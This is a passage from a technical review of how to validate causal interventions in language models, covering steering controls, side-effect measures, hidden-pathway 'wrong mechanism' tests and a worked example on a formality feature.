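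Many of the shuffled directions still pointed towards the target. All four that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.80 with it. To see why, imagine that every pair gives exactly the same difference, d. Shuffling the signs then gives some multiple of d, and once the researcher rescales it to the required dose, the "control" is either the real direction or its exact opposite. More generally, if u is the real direction at length 1, the spread of the cosines is approximately

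A = (root mean square of d_i·u) / (root mean square of ‖d_i‖)

Adding more pairs doesn't help, because shuffling shrinks the part along u and the total length at the same rate. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.61 here, and the measured value was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of dataset and layer in two Qwen models, simulated values ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

A researcher who assumes that shuffled directions contain none of the feature can therefore reject a correct claim. Luo and colleagues kept their original verdict because the p-value is still valid if the labels within each pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. They recommend publishing A and the cosines alongside it. They did this analysis after seeing the results, but it needed no new choices about the data because they could rebuild every control exactly.

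In the same 960 edits, controls whose cosine with the real direction was near 0 had 29% of its effect. The figure was 73% at a cosine of about 0.3 and 91% at about 0.7. Reversing the real direction gave −3.90, so direction clearly matters. But many quite different directions produce most of the effect, so beating random ones doesn't show that this direction is the one the model itself uses. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

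Luo and colleagues also ran positive controls to check that an intervention could pass their test, with 512 items and 999 controls of each kind. Steering English text to continue in French met the full criterion in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering away from toxic text met it in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passing results failed a check that allowed the signs to depart slightly from random.

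### Mirrored prompts and human raters

Shuffling the labels can't reveal a flaw they share. In the pairs used to find the anti-flattery direction, the desired answer always began with "No" and the flattering one with "Yes", so the direction might just make a model contradict people.

To test this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score for the correct answer in all four combinations of model and scoring method. But in three of the four, it lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that steering made the models more likely to disagree in general. Most evaluators would have used only the prompts with a wrong user and reported four successes.

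The results changed again when the models wrote their own answers. Three people rated 1,368 responses without knowing which edit had produced them, and agreed every time on whether a response was factually right. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17.2 percentage points without an unacceptable fall in that share for users who were right. In Qwen, the model with the only case that had passed both halves of the mirrored test, the rise was only 1.6 points, too small to count.

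Luo and colleagues planned to use an automatic judge, Gemma-3-27B, to extend these ratings to 246,528 responses, including those from all the control directions. Its agreement with the raters, measured by macro-F1, was 0.562, below the 0.80 they had required. Macro-F1 scores each category on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores, so a judge can't do well by handling only the most common category. The researchers therefore treated the judge's labels as exploratory. They have human evidence that steering improved DeepSeek's answers, but no confirmed comparison of its written answers with the full set of controls.

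### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can beat every control and still change properties it should leave alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure the intended and unintended changes directly in the activations. They train a "validation probe" for each property on data not used to design the edit.

Let p and q be a probe's probabilities before and after the edit. The total variation distance (TV) between them is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities.

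- Completeness = 1 − TV(q, target), using the probe for the property the edit should change
- Selectivity = 1 − TV(q, p)/m, using a probe for a property that should stay the same
- Reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Here m is the largest possible change from p. If the edit is meant to replace one value with another, the target gives the new value a probability of 1. If it is meant to remove a property with k values, the target gives each value a probability of 1/k, and the distance is multiplied by k/(k − 1) so the score still runs from 0 to 1.

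An edit to "The boy with the keys" might be meant to make the subject plural. If the subject probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.90, completeness is 0.90. If the other probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.95 to 0.57, the distance is 0.38. Since m is 0.95, selectivity is 0.60 and reliability is 0.72. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is near 0 if the original value was clear.

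Canby and colleagues used sentences like this one to test six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. The table shows final-layer results for four of the methods, each at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the number, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
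| INLP | Removes the number, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the number, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. No method was reliable at every layer; the non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits tended to affect BERT's verb predictions more.

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them must come from the difference between switching and removing. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes are partly responsible. Every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so the probes are never trained on activations without it and may be inaccurate on them. A removal that worked could therefore get a low completeness score.

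*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. But selectivity covers only the properties that someone has trained a probe for. In the BERT experiment, that was just the number of the nearer noun.

### Side effects on behaviour

SteerScope, the evaluation suite from Yang and colleagues, measures side effects in the model's behaviour instead. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models with up to 500 concepts. One extra control builds a direction from examples divided at random, much like shuffling signs. Eleven measures cover three kinds of damage:

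- Language quality: fluency.
- Abilities: knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, relevance to the instruction, and obedience to exact instructions.
- Safety and reliability: truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

For each measure, degradation is the loss compared with the unedited model, divided by the measure's range. The composite score is the average degradation across the eleven measures.

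Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer steering method, which had matched prompting on personality traits, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 out of 2. Its composite degradation was 0.12, an average loss of 12% of each measure's range. Stronger edits generally had larger side effects. Methods trained by gradient descent had better trade-offs than those based on simple averages of activations.

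Prompting's advantage over steering doesn't depend much on how the measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method both expressed the concept more strongly and did less damage than prompting. When most of the weight was on a few measures, this was still true in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

A composite score can hide damage because gains on some measures cancel losses on others. For instance, a model that writes nonsense complies with fewer harmful requests, and this counts as an improvement in the average. The measured damage also depends on the choice of prompts. On the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods reduced the relevance of answers more in four other languages than in English.

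Another approach is to set a limit on damage before choosing the edit. Raj allowed a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks and chose the most effective edit strength within that limit. An edit qualified only if the data ruled out a larger loss with reasonable confidence. This is stricter than requiring no statistically significant loss, because a benchmark with too few questions can miss a real one.

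On fresh questions, only 9 of 24 edits (37.5%) kept their effect and stayed within the 1-point limit, compared with 40 of 55 (72.7%) for the 3-point limit and 43 of 56 (76.8%) for the 5-point limit. Edits chosen under the 3-point limit also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among the three benchmarks the limit covered, by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Raj concludes that a claim about steering should name the abilities it was tested against.

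### Requiring several criteria at once

An evaluation can judge specificity and side effects together. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, features that supposedly detect grammatical errors had to meet three criteria at the same layer. The baseline was the model running on the SAE's unedited reconstruction. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of features, chosen at random from those that responded differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. This control is stricter than the random features in the SHIFT experiment.

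The study covers 13 types of error in six models, which makes 78 combinations.

| Criterion | Combinations that met it |
|---|---|
| Removal makes ungrammatical sentences more probable | 59 |
| Grammatical sentences stay nearly as probable as before | 12 |
| The edit favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones | 15 |
| All three at one layer | 1 |

A study that used only the first criterion would have reported error detectors almost everywhere. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.229. The features seem to lower the probability of sentences in general.

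A combined test can fail a correct claim if one criterion doesn't measure what it is meant to. The third criterion should compare how much the edit changed the probability of each kind of sentence, but the study's formula compares their log probabilities after the edit and requires the ungrammatical sentence to be more probable. In the agreement example, ungrammatical sentences gained 0.034 more than grammatical ones, but the edit failed the criterion because they were still 0.121 behind. For words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar context, the ungrammatical sentences were already far more probable, even when the researchers removed random features.

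### When a side effect is a true consequence

Some side effects follow from the intended change. For example, changing a city's country may also change its continent. Similarly, if an edit makes "keys" singular, a later "them" should become "it", but the tense should stay the same. Researchers should therefore list the expected consequences before the experiment and exclude them from the list of things that must not change.

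Side effects are common in activation steering. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had a language model score the text for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disruption can't explain the pattern.

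About 64% of the variation under steering lay along a single axis from elaborate to terse answers. For example, steering towards initiative also made answers more explanatory and less concise. Some of this overlap is true by definition, since a more thorough answer can hardly be more concise. But in text from the unsteered models, the largest axis accounted for only 8.6–10.0% of the variation. Behaviours that usually vary separately moved together under steering, which suggests that many of the steering directions also pushed towards longer explanations.

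Reversing an edit can help show whether a side effect is specific to the edit's direction or comes from general disruption. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved a model's score on a knowledge test, and that reversing the direction eliminated the improvement or turned it into a loss. General disruption would be more likely to do harm both ways. However, the effect of an unrelated feature mixed into the direction would also reverse, so this test can't show whether a side effect follows from the intended change or from a flaw in the direction.

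To test whether a side effect is a consequence of changing the claimed property, a researcher can compare the edit with a prompt that changes only that property in the unedited model. If the prompt produces the same side effect, the effect is probably a consequence. If it doesn't, the edited direction probably contains something else. Where no such prompt exists, a researcher could build a second direction from different examples of the same behaviour. A consequence should appear with both directions, so a side effect that appears with only one probably comes from the examples used to build it.

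*SteeringSafety* (2025) sorts 990 measurements of side effects into 515 harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 with no change. The harmful changes accounted for 84.3% of the sum of squared changes. Someone deploying a steered model would mainly care about the harmful changes, but for a claim about what a feature represents, an unexpected improvement counts against specificity as much as an unexpected loss.

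The expected consequences also depend on which behaviour the researcher steers. Ong and colleagues found that, among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough, so these two edits need different lists of expected consequences.

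## Checking whether the right behaviour came by the right route

An edit can match its reference, beat every control and leave other abilities intact, yet still work through computation that the model never uses on ordinary text. For example, an edit to a supposed plural feature might turn "are" into "is" this way. The claim that the model uses that feature to choose the verb would then get a false pass. The hand-built false passes in earlier sections show that this is possible. Researchers disagree about how often it happens in real models, and tests for it are recent.

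### A patch that opens a new pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how patching a single direction can give the expected output by the wrong route. The direction is the sum of two others:

- A disconnected direction, along which activations differ between prompts, but which has no effect on later layers.
- A dormant direction, along which activations barely differ, but which would change the output if they did.

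Patching along either direction alone does nothing, but patching along their sum turns a difference in the first into a change in the second, as happened in the earlier false passes.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden numbers. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always equals the input. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The table shows the effect of patching from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1.

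| Patched direction | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Disconnected: (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Dormant: (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Signal: (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Disconnected plus dormant: (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch would give the right output for any pair of inputs, so testing more pairs wouldn't reveal the problem. The only sign is inside the network, where the second number is now 2, although it is 0 on every ordinary input.

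Real models have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding the result to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one of these layers that seemed to encode the order of the two names in the gift-recipient task. They removed the direction's disconnected part and patched along the rest. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream, where "disconnected" meant having no effect on where the three most important later attention heads attend.

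The table shows how much of the right name's logit advantage each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of it. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, so the layer as a whole doesn't seem to pass on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which contain nothing learned from the task.

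They expect to find such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the layer's activations will reflect the passing signal and its output can imitate it. They therefore recommend searching for features in the residual stream, and supporting a successful patch with evidence about which components write to the direction and which respond to it.

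### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common but deny that it is an illusion. Activations need not vary only in directions that affect the next layer, so a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too. Removing that part can make a correct direction look wrong.

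They demonstrate this on the three-number network, whose output depends only on how far the hidden numbers extend along (0, 2, 1). The correct direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

The demonstration has a flaw, because the patch formula requires a direction of length 1 and the shortened vector is shorter than that. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the loss worse, but the arithmetic shows that rescaling restores the full output of 5. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling it produces exactly the same vector. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct direction. Removing the disconnected part therefore can't distinguish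 the correct direction from the misleading one in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion by a different argument. The GPT-2 figures already include the rescaling, so length does not explain the fall from 47% to 14%.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues call a failure to find any structure. In their own runs, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They add that the share of the logit advantage removed can be misleading. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the remaining probability, it removes half of the advantage without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to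 one signal, so three that each removed half of the advantage would together change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer from the source prompt. They suggest training the direction on many facts and testing it on others.

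The two groups mostly agree on what happens inside the models but differ on what to call it. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Neither group could count how many successful patches in a real model depend on a wrong route.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Edits to a model's internals often produce activations that no ordinary input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this divergence in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, and show that it is hard to avoid. Suppose, for example, that the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. They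 also found divergence in real models with three common methods: adding average differences, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and DAS.

Divergence is harmless if later computation processes the edited activation as it would a natural one, for instance because the unusual part has no effect on that computation. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit.

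Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active and to class B otherwise. The edit adds the average difference between the two classes to a class B input.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
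| First B input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit works on both B inputs, but on the first it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. On the second, it activates a unit that natural A inputs also activate. The same direction can therefore work by the wrong route on one prompt and the right route on another, so researchers have to check individual edits as well as the direction.

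A pernicious edit can also have a dormant effect, which appears only in some contexts. Consider an extended version of the network with a third class, C, and an extra number that represents the context. After the edit, the first B input goes to class A when that number is below 0.75 and to class C when it is above 0.75. Natural inputs never go to class C while the number is below 1. If all the test prompts had values below 0.75, the tests would miss this effect.

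Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A change along a disconnected direction doesn't affect a claim about what a layer passes on, but it could invalidate a claim about what individual weights in that layer do.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, the penalty also helped the edits work on new classes. But a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling the pernicious cases from the harmless ones.

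### Planting pathways in four models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases where the true route was known by planting extra pathways in four models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the 1.4B and 6.9B versions of Pythia). They then ran about 1.4 million edits on models with and without these pathways. The models chose between "are" and "is" after openings such as "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that" in the other.

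Each planted unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u·z(x) − b)

where z(x) is the input to a later MLP layer at the last token, and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value that u·z(x) reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers to them stay the same. An edit earlier in the model can push u·z(x) over the threshold and activate the unit. They planted 24 such units at a time, in four ways:

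- Silent: new units that add directly to the model's output.
- Hijacked: extra input to one existing neuron.
- Distributed: extra input to 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: extra input to 128 existing neurons, with a limit that keeps each neuron within its normal range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

They repeated each edit with the pathways switched off. If an edit that had produced the intended answer no longer did so, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

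### Distance is a poor warning sign

An obvious precaution is to measure how far an edited activation lies from natural ones and distrust the most distant. Liu and Chen tested this and other warning signs using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine success. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 2 and 5 and two genuine ones score 1 and 4, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect warning sign scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

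On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and kinds of pathway. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the genuine mechanism often needs a larger edit.

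Distrusting the closest activations instead wouldn't solve the problem. On the verb task, the same measures scored 0.47 to 0.62 in the two Pythia models, so neither a small distance nor a large one was much of a guide there.

Testing only on successful and unsuccessful edits together could easily have hidden this failure. Liu and Chen also scored all edits together on whether the pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural activation then scored 0.65 to 0.80 for the silent, hijacked and distributed pathways. The measure looked useful across all edits but failed among the successful ones, which are the ones researchers cite as evidence.

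### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the edit. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Make the edit and note the answer.
3. Repeat the edit, but force every later MLP neuron to stay within its range for that answer.
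4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

The score is

HPC = max(0, s · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD|

Here LD is the logit difference between the two answers after the edit, s is the sign of LD (+1 or −1), and LD_clamped is the logit difference with the neurons held in range. The median is over natural prompts, so a score of 1 means that clamping removed as much preference as the model typically has on those prompts.

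Suppose the typical logit difference is 4, and an edit puts "is" ahead of "are" by 3. If "are" is ahead by 1 after clamping, HPC is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, and the edit depended on unusual activity. If "is" is still ahead by 2.8, HPC is (3 − 2.8)/4 = 0.05. A harmless change along a disconnected direction scores 0 because it doesn't affect the later neurons.

Among successful edits, HPC had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for silent, hijacked and distributed pathways in every model. However, these pathways push individual neurons out of range, which is what clamping corrects. Liu and Chen defined the right answer by switching the pathway off, and for silent units clamping is almost the same operation. They therefore treat these three kinds as a sanity check.

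Results were much worse on the in-range pathways, which are the real test. AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. GPT-2 scored 0.94 on verbs but only 0.54 on gender. Liu and Chen then tried moving each layer's activations towards combinations of values seen in similar natural runs before clamping. This raised AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models, and for Qwen on verbs. But it reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen on gender, so the in-range case remains unsolved.

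A low HPC doesn't prove that an edit took the right route, because the test covers only MLP neurons at the last token and would miss a wrong route through attention or another token. A high HPC isn't conclusive evidence of a wrong route either, because later layers can react to the clamping itself.

### Searching for a direction can find the shortcut

DAS optimises for the intended answers, so it will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways. On the gender task, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on these pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. In most of these cases, high interchange intervention accuracy would have been poor evidence about the normal mechanism.

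They also prevented DAS from using the 32 main directions in which activations vary and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. This should have made most of the genuine gender signal unavailable, yet DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of gender examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

In GPT-2, it helped to train DAS with a penalty that keeps later activations close to natural ones. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS was also barred from the main directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the pathways. The penalty works when DAS can reach the real mechanism, but otherwise successes can still come by the wrong route.

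### How common the problem is in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to models without planted pathways and counted the successful edits that scored above 1. They added the gift-recipient task for three of the four models. In the table, "Restricted DAS" means DAS prevented from using the main direction of variation or the direction it would normally choose.

| Edit | Model and task | Successes with HPC above 1 |
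|---|---|---|
| Full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS | All models and tasks | At most 0.8% in any combination |
| Restricted DAS | Pythia-6.9B, all three tasks | 0 of 2,232 |
| Restricted DAS | Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 49 of 154 |
| Restricted DAS | Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 10 of 71 |
| Restricted DAS | Qwen2.5-7B, gift recipient | 0 of 206 |

The Pythia result supports Wu and colleagues. Restricted DAS succeeded on 24–33% of examples in that model, with no sign that neurons left their normal range. The simplest explanation is that the genuine signal is spread over many directions, so removing one or two leaves enough for DAS to find.

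The Qwen results for verbs and gender are the first in an unmodified model where the right behaviour may have come from the wrong mechanism. All of them came from edits at the last token and involved normally active neurons with unusually high or low values. Liu and Chen can't confirm that the model never uses this route, because an unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off.

In a positive control using models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The low rates for standard edits are therefore good evidence that those edits rarely depend on out-of-range neurons on these tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about unusual combinations of normal values.

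They don't settle the original dispute either. Makelov and colleagues had found the illusion inside MLP layers and recommended searching the residual stream, which is where Liu and Chen made their edits.

### Editing a state with a known rule

Another test is whether later steps use the edited value correctly, as they should if the edit changed a value that the model computes with. This test doesn't require knowing which activations are natural. Suppose a model tracks whether a total is odd or even, and an edit changes "odd" to "even". If the next move adds 1, the model should answer "odd", and if it adds 2, "even". If the edit only made the word "odd" more likely, the model would give the same answer for both moves.

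*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* applies this idea to a more demanding task. A model reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, while a hidden bit also depends on their order. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two versions of the task with different rules, Q8 and D8. They changed the hidden bit in the activations at the current state's token without changing the written text. The rule determines which state should come next.

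| Test | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next hidden bit follows from the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Same test with control edits | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Move-swap gap | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Follows the current move when a patched state comes with a different continuation | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The control edits changed the same number of dimensions, chosen either at random or from outside the directions that carried the hidden bit. For the move-swap test, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, using cases where the two moves lead to different answers. The gap is how often the model gave the answer for the actual move minus how often it gave the answer for the other move, so it would be about 0 if the model's answers after the edit didn't depend on the move.

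The last row tests whether the patch carries a ready-made answer. The researchers took the activation from a real run in which the same state had led to a different next bit. The model mostly applied the current move instead of repeating the other run's outcome.

Results were similar in Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state was 0.93 and 0.94. When the Qwen model wrote its own sequence of states, its final answer followed the edit in 72% of Q8 cases and 85% of D8 cases. Versions of the model that had not learned to write intermediate states stayed at chance, even though a classifier could perfectly read the hidden bit from the edited token.

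This is unusually strong evidence that an edit changed a value the model uses, but the researchers trained the model to write that value down at every step. The experiment shows what passing the test convincingly looks like, but it doesn't show that ordinary models store their intermediate results in a form this easy to edit.

The same task also shows how much an output test can miss. A steering vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads produced the target next state on 64% of new Q8 examples, not far below the state edit's 80%. But only 6–13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the state edit changed. The steering vector didn't write the value directly, though later layers may convert one kind of edit into the other.

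### Steering far beyond the natural scale

Most tasks have no exact rule for the next step, so the researchers asked whether steering at least recreates the activation the model would have when doing the task normally. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English words into Spanish.

Each prompt contained ten worked examples and came in two versions, one with correct answers and one with the answers shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task. Steering had to restore the right behaviour on the shuffled version. The effects below are a form of normalised recovery, where 1 is the effect of patching in the correct prompt's activation at the last token in the chosen layer and every layer after it.

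| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The natural length for the steering vectors is the size of the typical difference between the activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times that length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Shortening them to the natural length removed almost all of their effect, and so did replacing them with the real activation. The full-strength vectors therefore had their effect without putting the model into the state it would normally have reached at that layer.

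The researchers also subtracted the vector again at a later layer. If the model had turned it into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases they tested, across four tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

The comparison with natural activations covers only two combinations of model and task, each at one layer and only at the last token. The researchers chose them because steering worked well there. A model might normally build up its representation of the task over several layers and tokens, in which case no natural-sized edit at one point would be enough. A weak effect at the natural scale therefore doesn't show that a direction is unrelated to the task, though it does make success at 77 times that scale poor evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

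### Which claims depend on the route

The route may not matter if the claim is only that an edit controls behaviour. Liu and Chen accept out-of-range activity for such claims. Dormant effects are still a practical risk, so the tests should cover the contexts where people will use the steered model.

Successfully editing a fact in a layer doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. ROME replaces a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer, and researchers had found that it also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues later found that in the middle layers of GPT2-XL, many ROME edits were nearly equivalent to an activation edit along a single direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the edit almost completely stopped working. Relying on a dormant pathway in this way is acceptable if the aim is to change the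 model's answer.

A claim that a feature carries a variable is partly a claim about the route. So is a claim that the feature is necessary, because an ablation that gives later layers misleading input can stop the behaviour even if the model doesn't need the feature. Only some claims of sufficiency depend on the route. For example, "the model's plural feature is enough to produce 'are'" does, but "some edit at this layer can produce 'are'" doesn't.

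The route also matters to anyone who wants to monitor a feature in the unedited model. A hidden pathway is inactive in ordinary runs, so a direction that changes the answer only through such a pathway may not help predict it. In the three-number network, the misleading direction still tracks the input, but only because its disconnected half does. If a later change to the network stopped that half from tracking the input, the reading would be wrong even though the output stayed the same.

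## A worked success criterion, from claim to verdict

Suppose a researcher claims that a feature, F, makes a language model's replies formal. The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher writes 100 polite requests, such as "Could you please advise me on declining an invitation?", and uses a classifier to label each reply formal or informal.

| What the researcher runs | Formal replies out of 100 |
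|---|---|
| Unedited model, polite requests | 80 |
| Unedited model, the same requests in casual wording | 30 |
| Polite requests with F ablated | 35 |
| Polite requests with a random feature ablated | 78 |
| Model fine-tuned to be informal, polite requests | 5 |

The ablation holds F at its average value on the casual version of the same request. The polite wording and the rest of the activations at that layer stay unchanged.

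### Two references, two recoveries

Normalised recovery depends on which reference the researcher uses:

- Against casual wording: (35 − 80)/(30 − 80) = 45/50 = 0.90
- Against the fine-tuned model: (35 − 80)/(5 − 80) = 45/75 = 0.60

Both scores are correct, but they use different comparisons. The first shows that ablating F makes nearly as many replies informal as casual wording does. The second shows how far the ablation moves the model towards one that has learned to be informal whatever the request. On that second scale, casual wording scores only 50/75 = 0.67, so an edit that reproduced its effect perfectly would also score 0.67. A score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the researcher has missed 40% of the feature.

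Recovery can also be measured in the opposite direction, by giving F its polite value while the model answers a casual request. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches activations in both directions and reports the average recovery. For a claim like this one, reporting the two scores separately is safer. An average of 0.5 could come from 0.9 when F is lowered and 0.1 when it is raised, which would mean that lowering F removes formality but raising it adds little.

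### Comparing the same replies

The edit and the reference can produce similar totals while changing different replies. Suppose the 20 replies that were already informal stay informal. The other 80 divide as follows.

| | Ablation makes the reply informal | Ablation leaves it formal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual wording makes it informal | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Casual wording leaves it formal | 15 | 15 | 30 |
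| Total | 45 | 35 | 80 |

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to test whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures. The same calculation works here:

- Observed agreement = (30 + 15)/80 = 56%
- Agreement expected by chance = (50/80)(45/80) + (30/80)(35/80) = 52%
- Kappa = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = 0.10

If the two sets of changes were independent, about 28 replies would have changed in both cases, and 30 did. With only 80 replies, the 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.32, so the agreement may be due to chance. Geirhos and colleagues treat agreement beyond chance as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be using the same strategy.

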